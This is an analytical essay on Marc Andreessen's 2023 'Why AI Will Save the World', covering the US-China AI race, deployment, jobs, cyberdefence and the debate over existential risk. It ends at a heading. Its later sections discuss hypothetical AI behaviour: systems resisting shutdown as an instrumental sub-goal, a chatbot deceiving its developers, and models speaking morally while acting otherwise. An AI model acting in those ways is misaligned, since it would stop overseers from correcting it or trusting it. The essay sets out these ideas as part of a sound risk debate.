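# Marc Andreessen's call to drive AI into the economy "as fast and hard as we possibly can"

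## What Andreessen wrote in June 2023

On 6 June 2023, the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay of nearly 7,000 words, on the website of his firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). He argued that artificial intelligence would improve almost everything people care about and that most warnings about it were a moral panic, a spreading public fear out of proportion to the danger. He concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt AI as quickly as they could and achieve dominance in it before China did.

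Andreessen co-created Mosaic, an early web browser, and co-founded Netscape, according to his official biography, a16z's *Marc Andreessen*. He and Ben Horowitz started their firm, a16z, in 2009. It buys stakes in both new and mature technology companies, in AI and in fields such as health care, finance, games and cryptocurrency. It managed more than $100 billion as of April 2026, according to its *Who We Are*. Andreessen therefore stands to gain if AI companies prosper. On the day the essay appeared, Guzman (2023) pointed out in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’* that many of the startups Andreessen backs depend on AI.

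### The spring of 2023

The dispute Andreessen was joining was mostly about frontier development, the building of AI models more capable than any that exist. It was much less about deployment, the use of existing AI systems in businesses, government and daily life. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories would not agree, it said, governments should impose a moratorium. The institute named the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari among the supporters. The signatories did not want AI in general to stop, and hoped for a long "AI summer" in which people would enjoy the systems they already had and society would get time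 to adapt.

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for far too little. He had spent two decades on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. In TIME on 29 March, he wrote that if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like present conditions, everyone on Earth would most likely die. That is the extreme form of existential risk from AI, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future.

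Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, a falling ceiling on the computing power anyone may use for training, and a register of every advanced chip sold. He wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and accept some risk of nuclear war in doing so. Two days later he added that he meant conventional strikes, not nuclear ones, and that allied countries should carry them out even against a country that threatened nuclear retaliation. More than two months after that, Andreessen still listed "nuclear strikes on unregulated AI" among the things that people worried about AI risk look to for rescue.

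A single sentence with much more respectable backing followed on 30 May. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories held that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the two most cited computer scientists. Leaders of Meta, on whose board Andreessen sits, had not signed. Shin (2023) recounted in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'* that Sam Altman of OpenAI had also urged a Senate subcommittee that month to regulate the technology. Altman favoured licences for systems above a certain capability.

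Andreessen published his essay a week after the extinction statement. Later in June he explained his motives to Ben Thompson in Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI and How You Change the World*. He said the technology industry owes the public an explanation of what it is doing. He was also alarmed that "the hysterical freakout has arrived in Washington", and in Brussels too, and that demands for regulation had reached a point where he felt he had to respond. He compared the moment to April 2020, when New York City's appeal for rain ponchos to protect hospital staff provoked him to write an earlier essay, "It's Time to Build". He was therefore writing at least partly for lawmakers, which helps explain why an essay about technology ends with a programme for governments. Thompson, who largely agreed with him, remarked that the passage on China seemed likely to "resonate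 in Washington".

### The promised benefits and the five risks

Andreessen defines AI as a computer program like any other, which people own and control. He argues that smarter people do better in nearly every part of life, from health to income to resolving conflicts, and that intelligence applied over millennia produced science, medicine and modern living standards. Because AI adds to the supply of intelligence, he concludes, it should improve all of these.

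Andreessen concludes that every child will have an "infinitely patient" AI tutor, and every adult an AI assistant that also acts as coach and therapist. Scientists, artists, doctors and political leaders will have AI partners. He also expects productivity and wages to rise, the arts to enter a golden age, and wars to kill fewer people because commanders will get better advice. He calls developing and spreading AI "a moral obligation that we have to ourselves, to our children", and to the future.

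Much of this list involves deployment. Developers could have built at least a rough tutor or writing assistant on the models of 2023. But the list also includes curing all diseases and travelling between the stars, which nobody could have expected from GPT-4. Andreessen needs frontier development as well to get everything he promises, and he doesn't mention the shift from one to the other.

Before discussing the risks of AI, Andreessen offers a theory of who is warning about them. He borrows it from economists' accounts of alcohol prohibition in the United States, in which "Baptists" sincerely wanted the ban and "bootleggers" grew rich from it. In AI, he says, the bootleggers are chief executives who would profit from rules that shut out their competitors. This outcome is usually called regulatory capture, and preventing it is one of his main practical aims.

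He discusses five risks and rejects four. He calls the idea that AI will decide to kill everyone a category error. He argues that animals fight to survive because evolution primed them for it, whereas AI is mathematics and code, and it "doesn't want, it doesn't have goals". He also says the people who fear this outcome offer no testable hypothesis.

Andreessen answers the worry about hate speech and misinformation differently. He argues mainly that restricting such output would be worse than allowing it, and says little to show that the output is harmless. On social media, he says, every framework for restricting even terrible content grew into demands for more censorship under pressure from officials and activists. He also uses "alignment" in an unusual way, as the term of people who worry about social harms, and "AI safety" as the term of people who fear extinction. Ten weeks earlier, Yudkowsky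 had used "AI alignment" in TIME to mean the problem of surviving a superhuman AI. Andreessen's attack on alignment is therefore an attack on speech codes, and it barely addresses the technical question of how to get a system to do what its makers intend.

On jobs, Andreessen relies on a standard economic argument against the lump of labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that there is a fixed amount of work to share between people and machines. When machines make production cheaper, prices fall. Customers spend the savings on other things, and new industries hire people to supply them. Wages rise too, because employers compete for workers whom technology has made more productive. That is a fair account of how earlier machines affected employment over the long run. Andreessen then applies it to an unprecedented case, in which AI replaces all existing human labour. He says prices would drop to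 nearly nothing, demand would explode, and entrepreneurs would employ "as many people and AI as they could". If AI took the new jobs too, the cycle would repeat. But more demand for goods does not by itself create demand for human workers. Andreessen doesn't explain why anyone would hire a person at a decent wage if AI could do each new task better and more cheaply.

Andreessen also rejects the worry that AI will worsen inequality. He argues that the owner of a technology makes the most money by selling it to everyone, so prices fall and customers get most of the value. His examples are Tesla, which started with an expensive sports car and then made cheaper models, and the free chatbots that Microsoft and Google already offered. He blames present inequality on housing, education and health care, where in his view government keeps new technology out. His argument is good evidence that many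 people will have access to AI, but weaker evidence about wealth, since Andreessen himself says that Tesla's move into the mass market also made Elon Musk the richest man in the world.

The one risk Andreessen readily accepts is that criminals, terrorists and hostile states will find AI useful for doing harm. He rejects a ban because anyone can learn to build AI from free courses and open software, and stopping its spread would take a world government watching every computer. This argument is more convincing for deployment than for frontier development. Know-how and published models are hard to recall once they are out, but the largest training runs need great numbers of specialised chips, and Andreessen himself told Stratechery a few weeks later that there was a "massive worldwide shortage" of them.

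### China and the call for speed

After the five risks, Andreessen adds one more, which he calls real and probably the scariest. He writes that the Chinese Communist Party sees AI as a tool for controlling its population and intends to export that model through telecom networks, development loans and apps such as TikTok. He argues that "the single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance" and the West does not.

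Andreessen recommends the strategy he says Ronald Reagan used against the Soviet Union: "We win, they lose." He argues that Americans and their allies should put aside their "ungrounded panics", lean into AI, "win the race to global AI technological superiority" and make sure that China does not. In the process, he writes, they should drive the technology "into our economy and society as fast and hard as we possibly can", so that it does the most for productivity and for what people can achieve.

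Andreessen wrote "our economy and society", which is wider than "the economy". The AI tutor for children and the AI therapist he promised earlier would change how people grow up and look after themselves, and only partly how firms produce things.

The call is about deployment. The sentence just before it, on technological superiority, is about having better AI than China, which depends heavily on frontier development. A country can do well at one and badly at the other. Its laboratories might train the best model in the world while its hospitals and small firms hardly use it. Another country might train nothing remarkable and still get large gains by using freely available models everywhere. The dangers also differ, because deployment exposes people to the faults of systems that engineers have at least been able to examine, while frontier development produces systems whose abilities nobody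 knows in advance.

For this reason the call, read alone, is less opposed to the pause letter than its tone suggests. Someone could sign the letter, oppose training anything stronger than GPT-4 for now, and still want GPT-4 in every school and office. The signatories would still disagree with Andreessen about pace, since they wanted society to have time to adapt, and about the auditing and liability rules they asked for. The sentence about superiority does contradict the letter, because a laboratory cannot race for the lead if it stops training stronger models.

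Andreessen connects winning the AI race to deploying AI with the phrase "In the process". He wants the West to deploy AI while it is winning the race, and the reasons he gives in that sentence are prosperity and human potential. A reader could easily take the sentence to mean that putting AI into offices and schools is how the West will win, which it does not say. He makes the link only in the next sentence, where he calls all this "the best way both to offset the real AI risks" and to protect the Western way of life from China's vision.

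Andreessen can only mean misuse and Chinese dominance by "the real AI risks", because he has just declared the other four unreal. The sentence gives someone who takes extinction seriously no explanation of how speed would make it less likely. Even for misuse, the claim holds only if AI helps defenders at least as much as attackers and the defenders get it in time. Rapid adoption by ordinary businesses does not guarantee either, and Andreessen seems to recognise this, since his plan includes a separate effort on defence.

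### The five-point plan

Andreessen's plan takes up only about a page. He argues that big AI companies should be free to build "as fast and aggressively as they can", but that the government must not use exaggerated risks to justify protecting them from competition. AI startups should have the same freedom, without having to compete against protected incumbents or receiving government help. In his view, even startups that fail will have put competitive pressure on the big companies.

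Andreessen wrote that open source AI, meaning software and models that anyone may download, use and alter, should spread with "no regulatory barriers". He values it even where commercial products are better, because students everywhere can learn from it and people without money can use it.

Andreessen wants governments and the private sector to work together on each area of potential risk, using AI to strengthen society's defences. He wants them to use AI against malnutrition, disease and climate problems too. To deal with China, he would use the "full power" of companies, scientists and governments to bring Western AI to "absolute global dominance", eventually including China itself.

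Andreessen demands that government not interfere with companies and open source, but that it do a great deal about defence and China. These demands can be roughly reconciled if the state buys and uses AI but does not decide who may build it. That separation is hard to maintain, because a government that uses its full power to pursue national dominance will find it difficult to give startups no assistance, or to avoid favouring some large firms over others.

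Open source is also in tension with dominance, because Chinese laboratories can download any model that is open to everyone. When Thompson raised this, Andreessen replied that he assumed Chinese spies already had more or less daily access to everything the American laboratories did, so secrecy would gain little. If he is right, open release hurts the West less than it seems to, but a lasting technological lead is also much harder to keep.

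### What he left to law and government

The essay accepts some rules and explicitly relies on criminal law to deal with misuse of AI. Andreessen notes that hacking the Pentagon, robbing a bank, making a bioweapon and committing terrorism are already crimes, which the police should prevent where they can and prosecute where they cannot. He knows of no proposed misuse of AI that is still legal, but if one turns up, he writes, "we ban that use". He also concedes that every country outlaws some content, and that any service producing speech will end up with some restrictions. He was fiercer in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" that October, which, according to Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023), denounced attempts to regulate technology more brashly than Silicon Valley had heard for years.

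In the interview, he described engineering as work done "step by step", in which people build a thing, test it, discover its risks and find ways to contain them. He did not say that developers should skip testing. "As fast and hard as we possibly can" is an odd way to describe that method unless he means that nobody should have to prove a technology safe before releasing it. He told Thompson that the world would be much poorer if earlier generations had lived by such a requirement, which he called the precautionary principle.

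Andreessen's legal scheme covers how people use AI, but not how they build it. That works tolerably well for fraud or hacking, where there is a culprit to prosecute and society survives to learn from the crime. It doesn't cover a system that does serious harm that neither its developer nor its user intended. Yudkowsky's article was about that case, and he thought that with a superhuman AI there would be no second attempt. Andreessen leaves it out because he believes a machine without desires cannot cause such harm.

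## Whether a race with China justifies maximum speed

Andreessen never sets out his argument about China step by step. To get from the danger he describes to the speed he recommends, he needs four claims:

1. Chinese dominance is the greatest risk from AI.
2. The United States and China are in an AI race, a contest for a lead that would bring lasting power, and speed can win it.
3. Rapid deployment at home helps to win the race and also brings large economic gains.
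4. Speed offsets the other risks of AI.

He could be right about some of these claims and wrong about others. For instance, rapid deployment might make Americans richer even without a race with China, and if there is a race, moving faster might do little to help the United States win it.

### What China wants from AI

Andreessen wrote that China's leaders view AI as "a mechanism for authoritarian population control, full stop". Control is certainly one of their purposes, but he is wrong that it is the only one. The Chinese state uses AI to watch and censor its citizens, and its 2023 rules on generative AI require output to uphold "core socialist values".

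China's most comprehensive blueprint, the AI+ Initiative of 2025, is a plan for spreading AI applications through industry. Its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and cope with demographic change, according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article in Transformer. The planners do not mention superintelligence, or even artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. China's economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. Andreessen made his argument before the 2025 plan existed, but he could have read the 2017 plan, in which the government aimed to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The 2017 plan supports his view of China's ambition in AI, but not his view of its purpose.

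Chinese officials also worry about AI that nobody controls. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that policymakers were preparing for some of the risks that Anthropic researchers had warned of. On 3 November 2026 the planning agency said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026).

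Two weeks later Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published a still blunter warning, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"), by 青原 (Qing Yuan, 2026). Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint and might even come to threaten human survival, and that AI must always remain under human control.

Statements like these are easy to make. Qing Yuan also attacks export controls and promotes an AI cooperation organisation that China has launched in Shanghai, so the talk of shared danger has diplomatic uses, and it doesn't show that Chinese laboratories are careful. Still, the Communist Party prizes control and has its own reasons to fear AI that it can't control. That gives Washington something to negotiate about, which Andreessen leaves out.

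Chinese dominance could be a grave danger, but Andreessen ranks it as the greatest one by first dismissing the risk of human extinction. He also assumes that American dominance would be safe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators at home.

### Whether there is a race to win

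The case for racing is most persuasive if AI can soon improve its own successors. A small lead could then grow quickly, and the leading country might gain military and economic power that no rival could match. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar argument in 2024. He added that a healthy lead would make AI safer, because the leader could use part of it to work on alignment.

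The United States does have a large lead in AI computing power to protect. The Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites estimates that Huawei will produce only 1–2% as much advanced AI computing capacity in 2026 as the United States. Executives at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have said publicly that a shortage of advanced chips is holding them back. But this lead is mainly a reason to keep chips away from China. Selling advanced chips to China shrinks it, and American laboratories would not widen it by skipping a month of safety tests. Washington has repeatedly loosened its export controls, as Rendall and colleagues note, and now allows Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

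Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story of a race towards decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction" and concludes that US-associated actors constructed and promoted almost all of it. As evidence, his co-author writes in Transformer that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a serious state project to build AGI would need. Chinese companies also spend far less. Zhipu AI raised around $2 billion from its funding rounds and stock market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. Several prominent Chinese scientists don't accept the American view of how to reach AGI, and think that it will need a body that can act in the physical world.

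On this account, the fiction is dangerous because it could come true. If Chinese leaders conclude that the United States is racing for permanent superiority, they may feel compelled to race too.

This is good evidence against the idea that two governments are sprinting towards superintelligence. It is weaker evidence against a race between companies, since the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Low spending may also reflect a lack of chips more than a lack of interest. In a Hoover Institution working paper, the historian Niall Ferguson sees two "barely controlled" races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers (Ferguson (2026)). Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) takes a middle position. It accepts that the two countries are competing but argues that the word "race" hides the difference between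 their strategies, one driven by private investment and the other by state planning.

Whatever Beijing intends, Chinese models are close behind. The best of them in late 2026 is Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download and run it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days such models take to match scores that proprietary models had already reached, and put Kimi 93 days behind on 3 December. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites a Mozilla report that put the lag for Chinese open-weight models at about four months.

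When Kimi came out in October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored it at 55, between OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). American companies have released stronger models since. Benchmarks are also imperfect measures, because, as *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns, each one suits the models of its own period. And nobody outside the laboratories can score their unreleased models. The estimate of a three- or four-month American lead is therefore rough, but that is a strikingly small lead for a country with so many more chips.

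Part of the explanation is that rivals learn from the leader's work. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argues that a leader who speeds up often speeds up its rivals too. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. It disclosed little about how o1 worked, but the release proved that the approach worked, and DeepSeek matched it four months later. Rivals can also train a model on another model's answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic documented three Chinese companies doing this, with more than 16 million exchanges through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

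Arbel and Tokson concede that some technological leads have lasted for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. Those leads depended on factories, capital and manufacturing skill, which are harder to copy than an algorithm. They also doubt that self-improvement would make a lead in AI last, since they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to slow the leader. If they are wrong about that, a hundred-day lead could matter enormously. Otherwise, it is a useful commercial advantage that rivals keep eroding, and governments would not normally give up safety rules for that.

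### Keeping a lead in "math and code"

Andreessen's argument that a ban on AI would be futile is hard to reconcile with his hope of dominating the technology. If the best models are just "math and code", and "like air", no country can keep a lead for long. But if a lead can last because few companies have the chips to build such models, a government can restrain those companies.

He could reply that only a few companies can build new models, even though anyone can get last year's, which is roughly true. But the comparison with air would then apply only to existing models, so it wouldn't be an argument against pausing the training of new ones.

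His demand for unrestricted open source makes a lead even harder to keep, though open American models may spread American influence if people around the world build on them. In late 2026, openness is helping China at least as much. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind the proprietary frontier on Raschka's measure, nearly twice the lag of China's Kimi. Developers everywhere who want the strongest model they can download therefore have reason to choose a Chinese one. Andreessen has returned to this problem since 2023, including in a February 2026 conversation with a Cisco executive that a16z advertised as covering why open source "complicates the US-China competition".

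Openness isn't a way to stay ahead, though it may have other merits. When every country has much the same models, a country can get ahead only by using them better.

### Deployment, profits and jobs

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes the fullest case for this idea in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that with general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, a country's power depends more on how widely it spreads them through the rest of its economy than on whether it invents them first and dominates the new industries around them. Many accounts of national power focus on invention and those new industries.

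One of Ding's cases is how the United States overtook Britain in the late nineteenth century. Germany excelled in the new chemical industry, but the United States gained more by spreading machine tools and the manufacture of interchangeable parts across many trades. A century later, Japan led the world in parts of electronics, and many observers expected it to overtake the United States. It never did. Ding's explanation is that American firms adopted computers more widely, because the country had a large supply of ordinary engineers who could adapt the technology to each industry.

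If Ding is right, Andreessen's goal of driving AI into the economy is a better strategy than his goal of technological superiority. China is already pursuing that strategy through its AI+ Initiative, which aims to spread AI through industry. But Ding's history gives less support to "as fast and hard as we possibly can", because general-purpose technologies took decades to spread and the winners trained people to use them. The analogy with those technologies is also in doubt, because electricity and machine tools could not do the research needed to improve themselves. If AI can, inventing it first may matter more than it did for them.

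American businesses have adopted AI gradually. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reported in December that a quarter of US businesses use AI, including more than 60% of those in computing and publishing, based on Census Bureau figures. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect from AI on operating profit was unchanged at 37%, three years after Andreessen said that AI could bring the greatest economic boom of all time.

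He also forecast "record job and wage growth". The evidence on young workers, if anything, suggests the opposite. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen at Stanford found no widespread displacement in 2026, but employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible drop in total headcount. But Statistics Canada found little sign that AI was responsible for the fall in youth hiring, which also occurred in jobs with little exposure.

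Navin Girishankar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, also found mixed evidence. In the center's *Between Acceleration and P(Doom)*, he described remarkable stability in occupations exposed to AI, alongside more than 115,000 layoffs in the technology industry through May 2026. Andreessen has been right so far that AI would not cause mass unemployment, but the boom he predicted has not arrived.

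Andreessen discussed this with Girishankar on 25 June 2026 in CSIS's *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026). Andreessen was by then advising the President as a member of the Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. According to the summary published with the conversation, he argued that the largest effects of AI were still ahead and that many of the biggest barriers were institutional. He blamed regulation, policy choices and limits on infrastructure.

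This explanation is plausible for medicine and education, where licensing rules and public budgets determine what people may use. It is less plausible for the economy as a whole. No regulator stops a furniture maker or a travel agent from buying a chatbot subscription, yet most businesses still don't use AI. They may lack the skills or see no profit in it. Ding's account of how technologies spread would predict slow adoption even if no institution opposed it.

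The bottleneck argument also makes the forecast hard to test. Andreessen promised growth "if" AI was allowed to spread throughout the economy, so he can blame any shortfall on restrictions. A fair test would compare places or industries that do similar work under different rules. If he is right, wages and hiring should rise fastest where the rules are loosest.

### Speed and cyberdefence

Andreessen's answer to misuse is to give defenders AI as well. He proposed major efforts in cyberdefence and biological defence, and suggested countering fake videos with cryptographic signatures that prove where a recording came from. He had "no question" that a world full of AI would be much safer. Computer security is the best place to test this claim, since AI has already changed how both attackers and defenders work.

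In April 2026 Anthropic built Claude Mythos Preview, a model so capable at hacking that the company did not release it generally. Anthropic gave it to selected organisations so that they could repair their software first, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Epoch AI, a research group, found in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. In June Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

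Anthropic's Glasswing programme supports Andreessen in one respect, because defenders got powerful AI quickly and used it to find a great many flaws. Repairing them has been much slower. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers. A maintainer has to understand a flaw, write a repair that breaks nothing else and persuade users to install it. Releasing models faster doesn't give maintainers more time to do this, although AI that writes and tests repairs might eventually help.

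Researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, and VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. Attackers exploited only about 1.4% of them, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). That percentage has held steady, so the number of exploited flaws has also roughly doubled.

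Anthropic gave the defenders a head start by withholding Mythos from everyone else. Open release shortens such head starts. The Next Web reported in October that Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi's training, but the model still scored 81% on a hacking test on which its predecessor had scored 33%. Kimi's weights became public on 4 November, less than seven months after Anthropic restricted Mythos. Getting AI quickly to people who repair software therefore offsets the risk of misuse, but releasing every new model to everyone at once helps attackers at least as much as defenders.

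### A worked example

Suppose the claims about China and speed are partly true, so rushing makes a Chinese win less likely but also makes people more likely to lose control of AI. The following numbers are hypothetical.

| | Chance that China wins | Chance of losing control of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Without rushing | 30% | 5% |
| With rushing | 20% | 10% |

Let C be the harm from a Chinese win and L the harm from losing control. Counting the two outcomes separately, the expected harm is 0.30C + 0.05L without rushing and 0.20C + 0.10L with it. Rushing is better only if 0.10C is greater than 0.05L, so a Chinese win would have to be more than half as bad as losing control.

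Someone who expects loss of control over AI to end in human extinction will seldom accept a higher risk of it to stay ahead of China, because people living under Chinese dominance would still be alive and might one day be free of it. Rushing could be a reasonable choice for someone who thinks a Chinese win would bring permanent worldwide tyranny, while losing control of AI would be a recoverable accident.

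Whether rushing is justified depends heavily on how much it lowers the chance of a Chinese win and how much it raises the risk of losing control of AI. Suppose rushing adds five percentage points to the risk of losing control but, because knowledge leaks quickly, cuts the chance of a Chinese win only from 30% to 28%. A Chinese win would then have to be two and a half times as bad as losing control to justify rushing. If rushing instead added one point to the risk of losing control and cut the chance of a Chinese win by ten points, a Chinese win would need to be only a tenth as bad.

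The calculation also simplifies a good deal. China might win the race and then lose control of the AI it built, in which case the calculation counts the same disaster twice. An American lead might lower the 10% by buying time for safety work, as Aschenbrenner hoped, but a rush might raise it by provoking China into rushing too.

The risk of war also matters in deciding whether to race. Rendall and colleagues note that states have gone to war to stop a rival gaining a decisive advantage. They think a deliberate attack on a nuclear power's AI programme is unlikely for now, but would become more likely if its leading systems were visibly improving themselves. So the more decisive the advantage a country could gain from AI, the more reason its rival has to attack first.

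All of these numbers concern frontier development. Deploying existing models in clinics and small firms should barely change the chance of losing control, although it also helps pay for the next round of training. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's revenue at a rate of more than $65 billion a year. Someone who rejects the race on these figures can still favour rapid deployment for its economic benefits.

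Andreessen treats the chance of losing control of AI as zero, so he doesn't have to weigh it against the chance of a Chinese win. On that assumption, any reduction in the chance of a Chinese win is worth having, however small. His case for racing to build stronger models therefore depends on whether the assumption is justified.

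## The "moral panic" and "cult" charges, and the replies

Andreessen treats the chance of losing control of AI as zero, so he has to argue that the people who warn about it are wrong. He argues that a machine isn't alive and has no goals, and that nobody can test the claim that it will kill everyone. He also says the people giving the warnings have succumbed to a moral panic, that some of them make a living from it, and that others belong to a cult.

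Only arguments about AI itself could show that the risk is zero, because panicky, well-paid or cultish people are sometimes right. Andreessen partly concedes this when he writes that a moral panic does not mean "there is nothing to be concerned about", and that it "isn't sufficient" to impugn people's motives.

### "It's not alive"

Andreessen calls the fear that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error", meaning that it applies a concept to the wrong kind of thing. In his view, AI is code that people build, own and control, and it can no more acquire a motive than a toaster can. He held to this view in *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen* (Andreessen and Ellis, 2025), which discussed why AI is "best understood as code".

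Andreessen conflates being alive, having feelings and pursuing a goal. A chess program isn't alive and presumably feels nothing when it loses, but its opponent should still assume that it aims at checkmate. The safety argument only requires a system to have a goal in the sense that it picks actions that lead to some result, and picks others if something blocks the first ones. The danger to anyone in its way is the same whether or not it also wants the result as a hungry animal wants food.

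Christoph Janz, a venture capitalist who shares Andreessen's enthusiasm for AI tutors and AI medicine, made a similar complaint within days. In Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, he nominated the "it's not alive" sentence for a prize for packing the most questionable assumptions into the fewest words. He repeated the thought experiment about an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which, without any malice, converts all available matter into paperclips, including people. Janz said he would love to hear a good counterargument but had mostly found attacks on people's credibility.

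The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel conceded more. He agreed with Andreessen that people exaggerate the dangers of AI misinformation and inequality, that naive regulation would probably do more harm than good, and that a Chinese lead would be bad. But he disagreed that people would necessarily control AI. He pointed out that the engineers who built Chernobyl did not want it to melt down, and that AI could become more powerful than any human. This is a good answer to "built by people, controlled by people", because owning a machine does not guarantee that it does what the owner wants. It is a weaker argument that AI could cause extinction, because humanity survived Chernobyl. That argument needs a further reason to think an AI accident could be beyond repair.

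The humanities scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated Andreessen's whole essay, noticed that it describes an AI tutor as "infinitely compassionate" early on, but later describes AI as mere code that wants nothing. Andreessen could answer that the tutor only behaves as a compassionate person would, but a machine could also behave as a ruthless person would without feeling anything. Jacobs sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, but he thought Andreessen had promised to judge the question on its merits and then hadn't.

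### What researchers mean by "alignment"

Andreessen might have addressed the technical argument if he had not thought "alignment" meant speech codes. He is also wrong that the word had only recently replaced "AI safety". Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, and Yudkowsky's institute were already using it in the mid-2010s for the problem of giving a very capable machine the right goals. Point Nine uses it in the same way. In this sense, a chatbot that deceives its developers is badly misaligned even if it refuses to tell rude jokes, and one that swears might be well aligned.

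His complaint has some basis. AI companies use much the same training methods to make a model follow instructions and to stop it from writing offensive things, and they often call both alignment. "Whose human values?" is also a good question, and solving the engineering problems would not answer it. But Jacobs doubted that the people worried about AI are the ones who want speech codes, and cited Yudkowsky as an obvious counterexample.

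In the same passage, Andreessen predicts that AI will be "the control layer for everything in the world" and that how it is allowed to operate may matter more than anything ever has. He means this as a warning about censors. But if he is right, it matters just as much whether engineers can make AI operate as anyone intends.

### The debate with Sam Harris

Andreessen had to answer the technical argument directly on 28 June, in *Debating the Future of AI* (2023), an episode of Sam Harris's podcast. Harris, a writer who had long worried about superhuman AI, argued that a machine could do harm without being hostile, just as a builder who levels a field kills the ants in it without having anything against them.

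Andreessen replied that animals evolved to fight because their ancestors had to, whereas people design machines, which have no such history of conflict. This is a good reply to the kind of fear shown in *The Terminator*, because it removes the main reason to expect spite or a lust for conquest from machines. But Harris had not assumed either.

"Designed" also suggests more control than engineers have. They set up a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until a language model's outputs score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. This is closer to breeding than to drafting a blueprint. They also train the model on enormous amounts of text written by humans, who are products of evolution.

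Harris's other main point was that any goal leads to sub-goals. Whatever task a system has, it will usually do better if it keeps running, has money and computing power, and avoids interference. An agent told to win a lawsuit can't do so after someone switches it off. A drive for self-preservation could therefore appear in a machine that never evolved, because the drive is useful. This answers the category-error argument directly, and Andreessen's point about evolution doesn't rebut it. It doesn't follow that every AI will seize power, since a system with a narrow task, a short deadline and few permissions may have nothing to gain from trying.

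Andreessen's next answer was that a truly intelligent machine would question a foolish goal, such as making endless paperclips. But a machine can judge a goal foolish only by its other goals, and a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips has no others, even if it can outwit all of humanity. Philosophers call this the orthogonality thesis, the idea that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

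Andreessen came close to accepting the thesis on another podcast, Aarthi and Sriram's *Marc Andreessen on AI saving us all*, where he said that having sophisticated intentions "is not the same thing as having sophisticated capabilities". He meant this to reassure, since it implies that a very capable AI need not form plans of its own, but it also implies that such an AI need not have good intentions.

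This answer also conflicts with his claims that AI has no goals and is "controlled by people". A machine would need goals to reject a bad one, and people would not control it if it overruled instructions it considered foolish.

Andreessen also suggested asking GPT-4 about its morals. He was impressed by the results, and told Aarthi and Sriram that "you can morally reason with an LLM today" (a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT). This is his best answer because it appeals to a real system. Some older versions of the worry involved a machine that took orders too literally to understand what people meant, but GPT-4 could explain why people wouldn't want the world turned into paperclips.

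However, a system can know what people value without acting on it, just as a fraudster can pass an ethics exam. Developers train chatbots to give answers that people approve of, so one would expect them to talk admirably about morality whether or not they would behave admirably when they had something to gain. Harris worried about what a very competent system would do, and we can learn only a little about that from an interview.

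### Whether anyone can test the fear

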